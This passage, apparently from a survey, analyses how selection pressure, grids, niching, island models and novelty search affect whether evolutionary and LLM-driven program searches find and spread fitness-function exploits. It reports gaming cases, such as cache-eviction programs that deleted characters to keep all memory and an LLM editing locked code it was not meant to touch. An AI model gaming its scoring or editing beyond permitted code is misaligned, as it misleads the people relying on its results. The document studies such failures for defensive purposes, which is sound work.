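Rudolph argues that a good selection rule keeps the best solution but lets it spread slowly, so that the search can try more descendants of the other members before those members disappear. In his one-at-a-time model, the other members make up half the population on average during a takeover, whatever the tournament size. Doubling the takeover time therefore doubles the number of chances to breed from them. If the best solution is an exploit, such a rule would never lose it, but would give the search more time to improve honest solutions.

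### Premature convergence

*Premature convergence* occurs when a population loses variety before the search has found the best solutions available. The population can converge on a solution that does the intended task or on an exploit.

If the population converges on a local peak where solutions do the task as intended, evolution may not find the exploit. Once nearly every member is a copy of the same solution, only mutation can produce anything new. Goldberg and Deb suggest using takeover time as a rough guide to when this happens. In a population of 1,000, tournaments of two allow about 13,000 evaluations before then, and tournaments of seven only about 4,500. If the exploit lies several changes away from the intended peak, a search with larger tournaments is more likely to miss it. A designer who later weakens selection to get better solutions might then see exploits for the first time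 and blame the new setting, although the fitness function already contained the loophole.

Goldberg and Deb found that selection pressure was particularly strong in Genitor, an algorithm that breeds one child at a time and removes the worst member. With strong ranking, its takeover time for 1,000 members is only about 3.5 generations' worth of children. They suspected that the resulting premature convergence was why Genitor's inventor, Darrell Whitley, had turned to large or multiple populations.

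Weakening selection doesn't always help a search reach a distant solution. Lehre and Yao proved this for a problem in which a string scores one point for each 1 before its first 0, except that a small set of strings beginning with a few 0s gets the maximum score. A search can reach that set by flipping the first few bits at once, but only from strings whose run of leading 1s is about the right length, which can be set at half the string. A string with a much longer run has the wrong bits later on.

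Their algorithm uses linear ranking without elitism or crossover. When the target lies halfway up, mutation flips half a bit per string on average, and the best member averages about 1.28 copies per generation, the population settles near the halfway point. It then reliably finds the target in a time that grows only polynomially with the string's length. If selection is weaker by any fixed amount, mutation destroys leading ones too quickly for the population to reach the halfway point, and the time becomes exponential. The expected time is also exponential if the best member averages more than about 1.57 copies, because the population climbs past the halfway point and relatives higher up outcompete the few lineages still near the target, which die out. If the target were an exploit, selection that is too weak or too strong could keep the population from finding it. Lehre and Yao also showed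 that the right balance depends on the problem, so no single selection pressure could be safe against exploits in general.

When a population converges on an exploit, legitimate lineages disappear. In Oved and colleagues' transaction-scheduling task, one exploit scheduled 3 of 300 transactions. It was the top-scoring program in only 3 of 120 runs, but in those three it filled the whole upper part of the archive, scoring 21,277 against about 4,400 for the best legitimate programs. The researchers had to drop these runs from their comparison, which credited every other run with its best program that scheduled all the transactions. With a different language model, none of the 118 winning programs they checked used this exploit.

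Convergence on one exploit can also hide others, so it is poor evidence that the score has no other faults. Suppose a score has two loopholes, one worth 100 and the other 95. Once the first exploit fills the population, any new copy of the second loses every tournament that includes the first. The designer sees only the first loophole, and when they close it and rerun the search, the second exploit may take over.

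The program-evolution system of Ishibashi and colleagues tries to prevent such takeovers by having a separate language-model agent inspect each candidate's code after scoring. If the agent flags a candidate as an exploit, the system won't use it as a parent. The search can still sample the same exploit repeatedly, and any copy the agent misses spreads as it would without the check.

### Slowing the spread with a grid

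In the populations described so far, any member can compete with any other. In a *spatially structured* population, each member has a place and competes only with its neighbours. One common arrangement, the cellular evolutionary algorithm, puts the members on a square grid whose opposite edges are joined.

In *Modeling Selection Intensity for Toroidal Cellular Evolutionary Algorithms*, Giacobini, Alba and colleagues measured how long the best member takes to spread through a grid of 32 by 32 cells, or 1,024 members. For each cell, the search drew two members at random from a neighbourhood of five (the cell itself and the four next to it), and the better of the two replaced the cell's occupant if it scored higher. When all cells were updated simultaneously, copies of the best member filled the grid in 44 steps on average. For an unstructured population of the same size under the same replacement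 rule, a calculation like Goldberg and Deb's gives about 8 steps.

The grid slows takeover because an exploit can spread only from the edge of the area it occupies. Even if every cell copied its best neighbour at each step, one exploit would have 61 copies after five steps and 221 after ten. The number of copies grows with the square of time, whereas in an unstructured population it at first multiplies by a constant factor each generation.

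Stronger selection can't remove this delay entirely. Rudolph proved that if all members update at once and the best one never dies out, takeover on a regular grid needs at least as many steps as it takes to travel between the two members farthest apart. That minimum is 32 steps on the grid used by Giacobini and colleagues, and 500 on a ring of 1,000 members, where each has two neighbours. If a member next to an exploit copies it only half the time, the ring takes about 1,000 steps.

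The order in which cells are updated can remove much of the delay. When Giacobini and colleagues updated the cells one at a time, row by row, takeover required only about 22 steps, because an exploit copied early in a sweep could be copied again before the sweep ended. When they updated the cells in random order, it required 27 or 28.

Other changes slow the spread further. *On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008) reports longer takeover times when a tournament sometimes chooses the worse contestant. *From Cells to Islands* (2008) studies a rule that favours neighbours along one axis of the grid over those along the other. Over 1,000 runs on a 32-by-32 grid, takeover time rose with the strength of this preference, steeply so when the preference was nearly absolute. These changes are meant to stop the population from settling too soon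 on a local peak. Because they let more varied lines survive for longer, they may also give the search more chances to sample an exploit far from that peak.

A slower takeover gives a person longer to notice an exploit while honest solutions are still around. Suppose a researcher inspects a few random members every 20 generations. In an unstructured population of 1,000 with tournaments of two, the takeover could start and finish between two inspections. On the grid that took 44 steps, at least two inspections would fall during the takeover, and the researcher could compare the exploit with honest members or restart the search from them. A researcher who inspected only the top-scoring member would see the exploit equally soon in both populations, since it has the top score from the generation in which it appears. But by then the unstructured population might have no honest solutions left.

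## Fitness sharing, crowding, speciation and islands

On a grid, an exploit takes longer to spread but still fills the population eventually. *Niching* methods are meant to prevent this by keeping several distinct groups of solutions alive at once.

### Fitness sharing

Fitness sharing makes similar solutions divide their score, much as animals in one habitat divide the food. John Holland proposed the idea, and Goldberg and Richardson (1987), in *Genetic Algorithms with Sharing for Multimodal Function Optimization*, developed it into the method most people use. Each generation has four steps:

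1. Score every member as usual.
2. Measure the distance *d* between every pair of members.
3. Give each member a niche count, which is the sum of sh(*d*) over the whole population, itself included.
4. Divide each member's score by its niche count, and select parents on the result.

The sharing function is

sh(d) = 1 − (d/σ)^α if d is less than σ, and 0 otherwise

Here σ is the niche radius, the distance beyond which two members no longer share fitness, and α is usually 1. With α = 1, an identical member adds 1 to the niche count and a member half a radius away adds 0.5. A solution with no neighbours keeps its full score, while each of 50 identical copies keeps one fiftieth of its score.

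In the toy problem, the honest peak scores 80 and the exploit 100. Suppose they are more than one sharing radius apart. While the exploit is rare, its copies have high shared scores and multiply, but each new copy lowers the shared scores of the others. Growth stops when members of both groups have the same shared score, which happens when about 56 per cent of the population is at the exploit and 44 per cent at the honest peak, a ratio of 100 to 80. Without sharing, the exploit would have filled the population.

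This protection depends on the size of the scores. If the exploit scores a million, the honest peak's share is 80 parts in 1,000,080. A population of 100 would then hold 0.008 honest members on average, so in practice the honest group dies out. It would take a population of about 12,500 to average one honest member. Replacing each score with its logarithm would raise the honest share to about 24 per cent, but it would also shrink the differences between good and mediocre honest solutions.

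Designers often rescale scores in the opposite direction. *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited* (Sareni and Krähenbühl, 1998) describes raising scores to a power so that peaks stand out from their surroundings, but warns that too high a power lets "super-individuals" dominate and the population converge too early. In the toy problem, raising scores to the twentieth power cuts the honest share from 44 per cent to about 1 per cent.

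The 56–44 split also assumes that a member's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its shared score. When Sareni and Krähenbühl compared selection rules, a low-noise form of proportionate selection kept the groups closest to their expected sizes. Tournament selection depends only on which score is higher, not by how much. This limits the advantage of an enormous score in an ordinary search, but tournaments couldn't form stable groups in their comparison.

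### Crowding

Crowding restricts which member of the population a child can replace, without changing fitness scores. In Kenneth De Jong's original 1975 version, part of the population breeds in each generation. For each child, the algorithm draws a small random sample of the population, and the child replaces the member with the most similar genome. Ideally, a new copy of an exploit would replace an older copy rather than a legitimate solution.

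But the sample often contains nothing similar to the new individual. If an exploit makes up 10 per cent of the population and the sample has three members, the sample will contain no copy of the exploit about 73 per cent of the time, and a new copy will then replace a legitimate solution. Sareni and Krähenbühl attribute the method's poor record at maintaining several peaks to these replacement errors.

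Mahfoud (1995), in *Niching Methods for Genetic Algorithms*, removed the sampling. In his *deterministic crowding*, two parents produce two children, and the algorithm matches each child with one parent so that the pairs are as similar as possible. A child takes its matched parent's place only if it scores higher. (Some versions also accept a tie.)

Suppose a population of 1,000 uses deterministic crowding with mutation but no crossover, so each child competes only with its single parent. When the first exploit appears, it replaces its parent. Its children can then replace only the exploit, so they can't displace the other 999 members. An exploit scoring a million replaces only one member, just as one scoring 81 does, so deterministic crowding doesn't share the weakness of fitness sharing.

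Separate lineages can still reach the same exploit independently. On the 50-bit strings used earlier, a lineage one change away from an exploit needs about 136 children on average to reach it. After 136 children each, about 63 per cent of such lineages would have reached it, even if it never spread from one to another. If the exploit were three changes away, only about three lineages in 1,000 would reach it after 1,000 children each.

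Crossover also weakens the protection. Crossing an honest solution with an exploit can produce a child that inherits the few bits the exploit needs but otherwise resembles the honest parent. The child then competes against the honest parent and replaces it because the child has higher fitness.

### What theorists have proved

*The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* compares these methods on a function called TwoMax. A string's score is the number of ones or zeros it contains, whichever is larger, so the function has two equal peaks at opposite ends of the search space. Theorists ask how long a population takes to find both. If one peak is an exploit and the other is the intended solution, the question becomes whether the population ends up containing both.

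The basic algorithm adds one mutated child at a time and drops the worst member. In the table, *n* is the length of the string and *N* is the population size.

| Addition to the basic algorithm | Result on TwoMax |
|---|---|
| None | Almost never finds both peaks if *N* is small compared with *n* |
| Reject exact copies | Almost never finds both if *N* is small compared with √*n* |
| Allow one member per score | Almost never finds both, even in exponential time |
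| Deterministic crowding | Finds both with a chance of at least 1 − 2^(1−*N*) |
| Fitness sharing | Finds both if *N* is at least 3 |
| Clearing | Finds both if *N* is at least κ*n*²/4 |

*Clearing* is related to sharing, but the best κ members of each niche keep their full score and the rest get the lowest possible score. All three successful methods take time at most on the order of *N* *n* log *n*.

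Forbidding copies fails because a population can fill up with slightly different strings around the first peak it reaches. Deterministic crowding succeeds because each lineage climbs independently of the others. With ten members, the chance that they don't all end up on the same peak is at least 99.8 per cent.

Fitness sharing is more fragile than the table suggests. With a population of two, it fails more than half the time, and almost always when there are two children per generation. It can also lose the best solution. If a population of two copies of a peak produces at least four more copies and two near misses, the copies lower one another's shared scores and the near misses replace them all.

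The two hills of TwoMax also have equal heights, and according to the survey, the analysis of sharing is sensitive to absolute scores. Clearing works on versions with unequal slopes too, but its guarantee requires a large population, at least 625 members for 50-bit strings with one winner per niche.

### Shelter for incomplete exploits

Niching can help an exploit appear, but it also seems to protect against gaming by keeping legitimate solutions alive afterward.

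NEAT, a method for evolving neural networks, shows why designers want to protect low-scoring solutions. In NEAT, mutation can add neurons and connections as well as adjust the strength of existing connections (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002, *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*). A new neuron usually makes the network worse until evolution has tuned its connections, and ordinary selection would remove the network before then. NEAT therefore divides the population into species of similar networks and applies fitness sharing within each. A network with a new structure can start its own species, where it has some generations to improve before competing with the whole population. Stanley and Miikkulainen removed parts of the method one at a time and found that it needed this protection to perform well.

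To decide which networks belong together, NEAT gives each new gene a number when it first arises, so that it can line up the genes of any two networks. Green (2009) gives the distance formula from the original program as

D = c₁Nₑ + c₂N_d + c₃W

Nₑ counts the genes in one network that are newer than any in the other, and N_d counts the remaining genes that only one of them has. W measures how much their shared connections differ in strength. The coefficients set how much each term contributes.

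This procedure does not distinguish an unfinished improvement from an unfinished exploit. The TwoMax proofs show a similar effect. Under fitness sharing, a population that starts on one hill climbs it until the top is crowded. The lowest member then gains from moving away, so it goes back down the slope and eventually climbs the other hill. Clearing gives every individual that loses the same minimal score, so these individuals can wander across a valley of any depth. If the first hill leads to an intended solution and the second to an exploit, both methods find an exploit that the basic algorithm would almost certainly miss.

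The niche radius and the depth of the valley determine whether sharing can protect honest solutions without sheltering incomplete exploits. Suppose the toy exploit needs four changes, distance is the number of changes, and α is 1. When the exploit fills the population, honest solutions can recover only if sh(4) is below 80/100, which requires a radius under 20. Now suppose each of the first three changes lowers the score by ten points, to 70, 60 and 50. In a population of honest solutions, these incomplete exploits can spread only if the radius is below 8. Any radius between 8 and 20 therefore protects honest solutions without sheltering incomplete exploits.

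If each change lowers the score by only two points, the intermediates can become established at any radius below 40. Every setting that protects honest solutions then also protects incomplete exploits. A designer who doesn't know about the loophole can't tell which case applies.

Niching has a better balance of benefit and risk when an exploit is a single change away, because there are no intermediates for it to preserve, and it offers only a chance of keeping honest solutions. When an exploit lies behind a wide fitness valley, niching may help the population reach an exploit that an ordinary search would never have found, although the designer is then also more likely to have an honest solution to compare with it.

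### Similar genomes and similar behaviour

All these methods except islands depend on a measure of similarity. The measure can compare genomes (genotypes), for example by counting differing bits, or what the solutions do (phenotypes). TwoMax shows how much the choice can matter. Theorists have proved that clearing works on it with either kind of distance, but the proof for sharing defines distance as the difference in the number of ones.

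An exploit can have almost the same genome as a legitimate solution but behave differently. In the cache-eviction experiments of Poudel and colleagues, deleting a few characters turned a program that kept 17 per cent of a language model's working memory into one that kept all of it. A measure of code similarity would probably put the two programs in the same niche, where the exploit would win because it scores higher. Comparing how much memory each program kept would separate them.

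The opposite mistake happens when one exploit has many genetic forms. For example, creatures of different shapes can all score well by falling over. If ten such forms each score 100 and lie far apart in genome space, fitness sharing treats them as ten niches, and a legitimate peak at 80 gets only about 7 per cent of the population. If the distance measure grouped all ten together as falling, the legitimate peak would get about 44 per cent.

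Comparing behaviour isn't always practical. Stanley and Miikkulainen compared genomes instead because they wanted to protect new structures, which may not yet change behaviour. Holland's earlier form of sharing grouped individuals by performance.

### Islands

An island model splits the population into subpopulations, called islands, that evolve separately. Periodically, each island sends copies of some members, usually its best, to one or more neighbours. The designer chooses how often islands exchange members (the migration interval), how many they send, and which islands are neighbours. The model needs no measure of similarity between members, and each island can run on a separate computer.

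If 12 islands form a ring and each sends members only to the next, an exploit that arises on one island needs 11 migrations to reach the last. With a migration every 50 generations, the last island stays free of that exploit for 550 generations, far longer than an exploit takes to spread through a single population. Without migration, the other islands would never receive it, but they might find it themselves.

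Sudholt's survey gives an example in which this separation is valuable. The task is to find a route that uses every connection exactly once in a network of two loops that meet at a point. A search that reaches this point takes a wrong turn one time in three and can correct it only slowly. If five islands evolve separately for long enough, the chance that all of them go wrong is 1 in 243. If migration is too frequent, the first island to reach the point passes its choice to the others, and most of the benefit disappears.

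Islands with moderate migration can also find solutions that neither a single population nor isolated islands would. The survey describes a problem made of successive blocks, each of which requires a choice between a path that continues and one that soon ends. Islands on the continuing path overwrite those that got stuck, so the system reaches the best solution in polynomial time, whereas a single population or isolated islands need exponential time. If the best solution to such a problem were an exploit, moderate migration would make it much easier to find.

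Language-model systems also use islands. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) describes how each island in OpenEvolve keeps its own history and its own archive of top programs, and periodically exchanges high-scoring programs with the others. This exchange favours exploits, since they have the highest scores.

Rules for rescuing weak islands may be worse. FunSearch, Google DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaEvolve, resets islands that score poorly. *FunFuzz* (2026), which evolves test programs for compilers, uses a gentler rule that removes the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of each weak island's members and copies in 10 per cent of each strong island's population. Once an exploit has spread through some islands, those that still hold only legitimate solutions would rank as weak, and either rule would start to remove those solutions.

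Populations split into islands can still lose their variety. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) evolved programs for analysing cosmological data with five islands, a grid that stored varied programs, and a separate archive of the best. In several early runs, all the islands converged on nearly identical programs. The researchers had to adjust the migration interval, the fraction of programs that migrated and several settings outside the island model. They found that trial runs of 30 to 50 generations were enough to spot the problem.

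One reason may be that each island does little between exchanges. By default, members migrate every five generations, and in the statistics for the final runs, each new program counts as one generation. If the migration interval uses the same unit, each of the five islands produces about one program between exchanges.

MadEvolve's searches also found a loophole in a task to reconstruct the early distribution of matter in the universe. The first score averaged accuracy equally over all distance scales, so evolved programs gave up accuracy at large scales, which matter most for the science, in return for slight gains at small ones. Li and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty for poor large-scale accuracy. They don't report whether the runs that found the loophole were the ones whose islands had collapsed, so the case shows only that islands and a varied archive didn't prevent gaming.

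### The cache-eviction runs

Poudel and colleagues come closer to a comparison, because they varied the number of islands and reported which runs produced exploits. They used OpenEvolve to find rules for shrinking a language model's working memory. Each island kept a grid of programs, indexed by code length and how different the code was, and passed its top programs to neighboring islands in a ring.

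A first run from a simple starting program produced a mediocre rule. Four more runs then used settings intended to increase diversity, and a longer run followed. The *temperature* setting controls how random a language model's output is.

| Run | Steps | Islands | Population | Temperature | Migration | Exploit became best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 500 | 3 | 200 | 0.7 | 15% every 20 generations | No |
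| Redux-1 | 500 | 9 | 400 | 0.7 | 25% every 10 | No |
| Redux-2 | 500 | 9 | 400 | 1.0 | 25% every 10 | Yes |
| Redux-3, version 1 | 500 | 9 | 400 | 1.2 | 25% every 10 | No |
| Redux-3, version 2 | 500 | 12 | 600 | 0.9 | 30% every 5 | Yes |
| Long run | 1,500 | 12 | 600 | 0.5 | Not listed in the paper | Yes |

The exploits in Redux-2 and the second version of Redux-3 each scored 95.6, against 95.7 for a model with its full memory. Poudel and colleagues became suspicious because the scores were so close. They found that both programs were missing the same characters and kept everything in memory. When they restored the characters and tested the programs with 88 per cent of the memory discarded, the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0, which showed that the exploit had hidden one passable rule and one very poor one.

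The honest program that led the long run at step 1,073 combined three measures of how much attention each entry receives. It scored within about half a point of the project's best rule, which had started from a much better program. The exploit that led at step 1,264 came from a different lineage on another island. In the 191 steps between them, each of the 12 islands would have received about 16 new programs, of which roughly two would have been accepted, since only about 12 per cent of programs passed the evaluator's checks. Even with so few accepted programs, the honest one was lost, and Poudel and colleagues say only that the search discarded it.

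Six runs are too few to tell whether more islands lead to more gaming. Exploits didn't win in the one run with three islands, but they won in one of the three runs with nine and both runs with 12. Even if the number of islands made no difference, there would be a one-in-five chance that the three runs won by exploits included both 12-island runs.

The runs also differed in many other ways. Population size rose with the number of islands. In the 500-step runs migration also became more frequent, so the islands in the second version of Redux-3 may have been less isolated than those in the first run. Temperature changed from run to run. The long run had three times as many steps in which to find the deletion, and it might have counted as honest if it had ended at step 500. It also had a different random seed from the four Redux runs, and each setting had only one completed run. Two repeats of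 the long run with other seeds stalled before saving any results.

In the wider project, five short runs, each with three islands and at most 100 steps, made mutations with a language model that reasoned before answering. Poudel and colleagues report no exploits in these runs. The Redux runs and the long run used the same model with reasoning switched off. The researchers think reasoning models are more likely to respect limits that the software doesn't enforce, but the short runs can't test this because exploits had far less time to emerge in them.

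Those limits may matter more than any diversity setting. During the long run, markers in the code showed which part the language model was meant to change, and the function that cut the list was outside that part. But the prompt didn't mention the markers, and OpenEvolve accepted edits anywhere in the file. Earlier in the run, an edit on another island had reduced a locked data structure from 22 fields to five. According to Poudel and colleagues, the honest lineage had kept the locked code intact by accident.

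*Let the Barbarians In* recommends small edits over whole-file rewrites and advises removing code that evolution doesn't need to change. The long run used small edits, and the exploit was one of them. Limiting the size of an edit doesn't help if the software doesn't also control which code can be edited.

The evaluator is a further complication, because a working check on the number of entries kept would have rejected all three exploits immediately, however many islands the search had. Poudel and colleagues describe adding such a check after the Redux exploits, and the paper also lists one for the long run, but the evaluator still accepted the exploit in that run.

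### Added diversity and the best score

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) describes a larger experiment that tested whether adding diversity improves results. The researchers built 12 versions of the software that picks parent programs, writes prompts and stores results, and ran them on five tasks, including circle packing and finding the shortest route through 100 cities. New solutions became more alike as a run went on.

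They then ran all 12 versions with five different rules for rejecting solutions that resembled existing ones. Some rules rejected solutions whose text was too similar by a numerical measure, some used a language model to judge close cases, and one rejected only exact duplicates. On four of the five tasks, the rules made the solutions more varied on average. The rules rarely improved the best score. On circle packing, the average best total was 2.44 without any rule and between 2.04 and 2.34 with one. On a job-scheduling task, one rule slightly improved the result and the other four worsened it.

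Three established systems, including OpenEvolve, generally produced more varied solutions than the 12 simple versions but didn't consistently score higher. The scores of a run's first 15 solutions predicted its final result better than variety did. Runs with good early solutions could do well even after losing variety, while diversity rules didn't reliably help runs that began badly.

Sakarvadia and colleagues measured scores but didn't count exploits, so their results can't show whether diversity increased gaming. But the average circle-packing totals rule out exploits like those Ishibashi and colleagues reported, which scored above ten billion. The rules compared the text of solutions, so they could have admitted many programs that were written differently but did the same thing.

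To remedy this, they spent part of the budget on many independent attempts, then started the main search from the highest-scoring ones. This improved the three established systems by 2 to 21 per cent. It would also bring any exploit among those attempts straight into the starting population, unless someone checked the attempts first.

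## Novelty search and deceptive scores

The methods in the previous section protect variety, but a higher score still helps a candidate breed. *Novelty search* ignores the score and favours candidates whose behaviour differs most from anything the search has already produced. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced it in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) to solve problems where selecting for higher scores leads a search in the wrong direction.

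### How novelty search works

Almost any evolutionary algorithm can run novelty search, because only the basis for selection changes. Each generation has four steps:

1. Run every candidate and record its *behaviour descriptor*, a few numbers that summarize what it did. For a robot in a maze, these could be the coordinates of the place where it stopped.
2. Calculate each candidate's novelty by comparing its descriptor with those of the current population and of an *archive* of past candidates.
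3. Add a candidate to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
4. Select the most novel candidates as parents.

The novelty of a candidate *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μ_k)]

Here μ₁ is the closest descriptor in the population or archive, μ₂ the next closest, and so on. If *k* is 3 and a robot stops 10, 12 and 14 units from the three nearest earlier stopping points, its novelty is 12. Once three robots have stopped on exactly the same spot, the next robot to stop there has a novelty of 0.

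The archive discourages the search from returning to behaviours that the population has abandoned. Lehman and Stanley set *k* to 15. Their threshold for entering the archive fell by 5 per cent if 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry, and rose by 20 per cent if more than four candidates entered in that time. *BR-NS* (2021) proposes a version of novelty search without an archive, but notes that earlier versions that measured novelty only against the current population seemed to cover the range of behaviours less evenly.

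In novelty search, faults in the task's score don't affect which individuals reproduce, although the novelty measure can also have faults. Novelty search also makes it harder for an exploit to take over the population, because copies of the exploit behave alike and each new copy makes the others less novel. Unlike the protection from fitness sharing, this effect doesn't weaken when the exploit's score is extremely high.

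### Deception

A score is *deceptive* when following higher scores leads away from the target. David Goldberg's original 1987 definition called a problem deceptive if combining its good components didn't lead to the best solution. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) more loosely call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the target in a reasonable time. They blame the score rather than the algorithm. Their definition covers more problems, but it doesn't help a designer predict which scores will be deceptive.

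Deception arises because the steps towards a solution may not resemble the solution. Lehman and Stanley's example is Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like. Users arrived at recognizable cars, faces and butterflies, mostly from recent ancestors that looked like something else. When researchers later made such pictures the explicit target, the same algorithm couldn't evolve them again effectively. The ancestors of an exploit could also look unlike it, so a designer who watches for programs that resemble known exploits might not recognize one that is still evolving.

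### The maze and walking experiments

In their first experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated wheeled robot through a maze. Six sensors measured the distance to obstacles and four gave the direction of a target point. The objective-driven version scored each robot by how close to the target it finished, so a robot that ended in a dead end near the target scored well. The novelty version used the finishing position as its descriptor. Both used NEAT with the same settings, and a control version gave the robots random scores. Each version had 40 runs on each of two maps, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

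| | Novelty search | Objective-driven search | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze: runs that reached the target | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze: average evaluations needed | 18,274 | 56,334 | Not given |
| Hard maze: runs that reached the target | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

To solve the hard maze, a search had to explore areas with much lower scores than the dead ends. Objective-driven search did no better than a search with random scores. NEAT already includes fitness sharing, which protects varied networks, but that wasn't enough to overcome the deception. In *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*, Velez and Clune (2014) later had to run objective-driven search 306 times to get 50 robots that solved this maze.

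Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, added a harder task. A two-legged robot had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as it could, and a fall ended the attempt. Objective-driven search selected for the square of the distance travelled, while novelty search used the robot's position at each second as its descriptor. Across 50 runs of each method, the best robots travelled an average of 4.04 metres with novelty search and 2.88 metres with objective-driven search. The longest walks were 13.7 and 6.8 metres, respectively. Four-fifths of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40 per cent of the objective-driven runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

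The trap in the walking task is close to an exploit. A distance score can reward a robot for falling as far as possible, as it did with Karl Sims's towers, and a designer who wants walking would count a long fall as cheating. Novelty search also rewards new ways of falling, but the number of these is limited, and eventually a robot has to stay upright to do anything new. The experiment doesn't show that novelty search produces fewer exploits, though, because Lehman and Stanley judged each run by the robot that travelled farthest and didn't report how many of the others merely fell.

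They also warn against concluding that novelty search is "better". It doesn't tend to refine the solutions it finds, so they suggest tuning the most promising ones with an objective-driven search. That second search would also tune any exploits among them.

### Deception that hides an exploit

The hard maze can also represent a flawed simulator. Suppose the designer would be satisfied with a robot that parks in the dead end, and a software fault awards the top score at the target point. With the scores unchanged, objective-driven search would find the fault in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39. The deceptive scores that kept objective-driven search from a solution would now keep it from an exploit, and most of its runs would not show the designer that the simulator was faulty.

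Which search is more likely to find an exploit therefore depends on where the score leads:

| Higher scores lead towards | Objective-driven search | Novelty search |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit | Climbs to the exploit, which then tends to take over | May sample the exploit, but has no reason to stay there |
| An honest peak, away from the exploit | Usually settles on the honest peak | May pass the honest peak and reach the exploit |
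| A dead end, away from both | Usually finds neither | May find either or both |

Novelty search removes the incentive to exploit the score, but it also removes the selection for higher scores that would have kept the search away from the exploit. In the toy problem, a search that accepts only improvements has to make all the changes towards the exploit at once, which takes about 16 million evaluations on average for four changes in a 50-bit string. Novelty search can keep a candidate with one of the changes, despite its lower score, if the change makes it behave in a new way. Each further change then takes at most about 135 children of the right parent on average, although the search also produces children from many other parents.

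Novelty search protects incomplete exploits only if they behave differently from earlier candidates. If the first three changes have no visible effect, a candidate with them looks like a duplicate of its non-exploiting ancestors. Novelty search then doesn't protect it, and the search has to reach the exploit by chance.

### Uniform coverage

In the maze experiments, the finishing points from novelty search spread fairly evenly over the map, while those from objective-driven search bunched in the dead ends. In *Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective*, Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) propose a general model of this pattern and argue that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like a process that draws uniformly at random from the possible behaviours. No one can program such a process directly, because an algorithm can choose only genomes, and the relation between a genome and its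 behaviour is complicated.

If novelty search covers the reachable behaviours uniformly, the chance of finding an exploit depends on its share of those behaviours, regardless of how many genomes produce it. Suppose a designer divides a robot's possible finishing positions into a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and an exploit occupies one cell. Each candidate then has a 1 in 2,500 chance of landing in that cell, so 7,500 candidates would give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit.

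Random sampling of genomes can produce behaviours in very different proportions from novelty search. If half of all random genomes make a robot topple over near its starting point, half of a random population will do so. But those falls may fill only three or four cells of the grid, so novelty search would in time give them well under 1 per cent of its candidates. An exploit that very few genomes produce would turn up more often under novelty search than in random sampling. If it had one cell to itself, it would appear about 100 times in 250,000 evaluations, which is enough for someone to find it but far too few to fill a population.

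An exploit can also account for a very large share of the reachable behaviors. A simulator fault that lets a robot pass through the outer wall of a maze would open up all the space beyond it. Lehman and Stanley deliberately made a similar change to the task by removing two outer walls from the hard maze. Robots could then do something new just by heading in a slightly different direction. Novelty search reached the target in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 39 of 40 in the enclosed maze. Objective-driven search reached it in 2 of 100, so going back to the score would not have helped.

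The uniform model describes the eventual result of the search, but a real run may stop long before reaching it. A rare exploit still needs ancestors that behaved in new enough ways to be selected for breeding. The descriptor also determines which behaviours count as the same. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) studies how changing the descriptor affects the number of evaluations the search needs.

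Novelty search keeps moving after it has visited every region. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) ran it for 1,000 generations on three problems, including the hard maze and a robotic arm that pushes a ball. Throughout the runs, the search favoured parents whose children behaved in varied ways. The researchers explain that coverage is never perfectly even, so candidates keep gaining novelty by moving into whichever areas are thinly populated at the time. The search may therefore get further chances to find an exploit that it missed on its first pass through a region.

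Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, object to the comparison with random search. They argue that a search with an archive of where it has been should be able to do better than one that draws at random. If so, the figures above underestimate how quickly novelty search would find a one-cell exploit.

### Searches that get lost

Velez and Clune tested the common criticism that novelty search amounts to trying everything until something works. They took 50 robots that novelty search had evolved in the hard maze and moved them to a new maze with about five times the area. Without further evolution, the robots explored significantly more of the new maze than robots with random networks did, and there was no significant difference between them and robots from objective-driven search. The robots had apparently acquired general skills, such as avoiding walls, because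 they needed them to reach new places. Those skills would be equally useful for reaching a faulty part of a simulator.

Selecting for novelty alone may not be enough when the number of possible behaviours is enormous. Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, argued that earlier tests had used problems with few distinct solutions. They found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for the score on a task with many more. Gomes and colleagues (2013), who evolved controllers for robot swarms, raised the problem that novelty search can devote many of its evaluations to behaviours that are new but useless.

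The length of the descriptor doesn't reliably predict this failure. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley recorded a maze robot's position up to 200 times per attempt, which gives a descriptor of 400 numbers. Novelty search still solved the hard maze consistently and about as quickly. It can't have covered more than a tiny fraction of so large a space, so uniform coverage doesn't explain the result. Lehman and Stanley suggest that it succeeded because of the order in which it discovered behaviours. NEAT starts with small networks and adds to them gradually, and small networks tend to produce simple, regular behaviour. In a run like this, an exploit that a small network can perform would probably appear early, and one that needs elaborate control might never appear.

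Full coverage becomes harder as the number of dimensions rises. Bowman and Grindrod built an archive by accepting only points that were far enough from all earlier ones. Small spheres around the accepted points filled about 43 per cent of a two-dimensional test region, 21 per cent of a three-dimensional one and 0.5 per cent of a six-dimensional one, leaving gaps where an exploit could easily lie.

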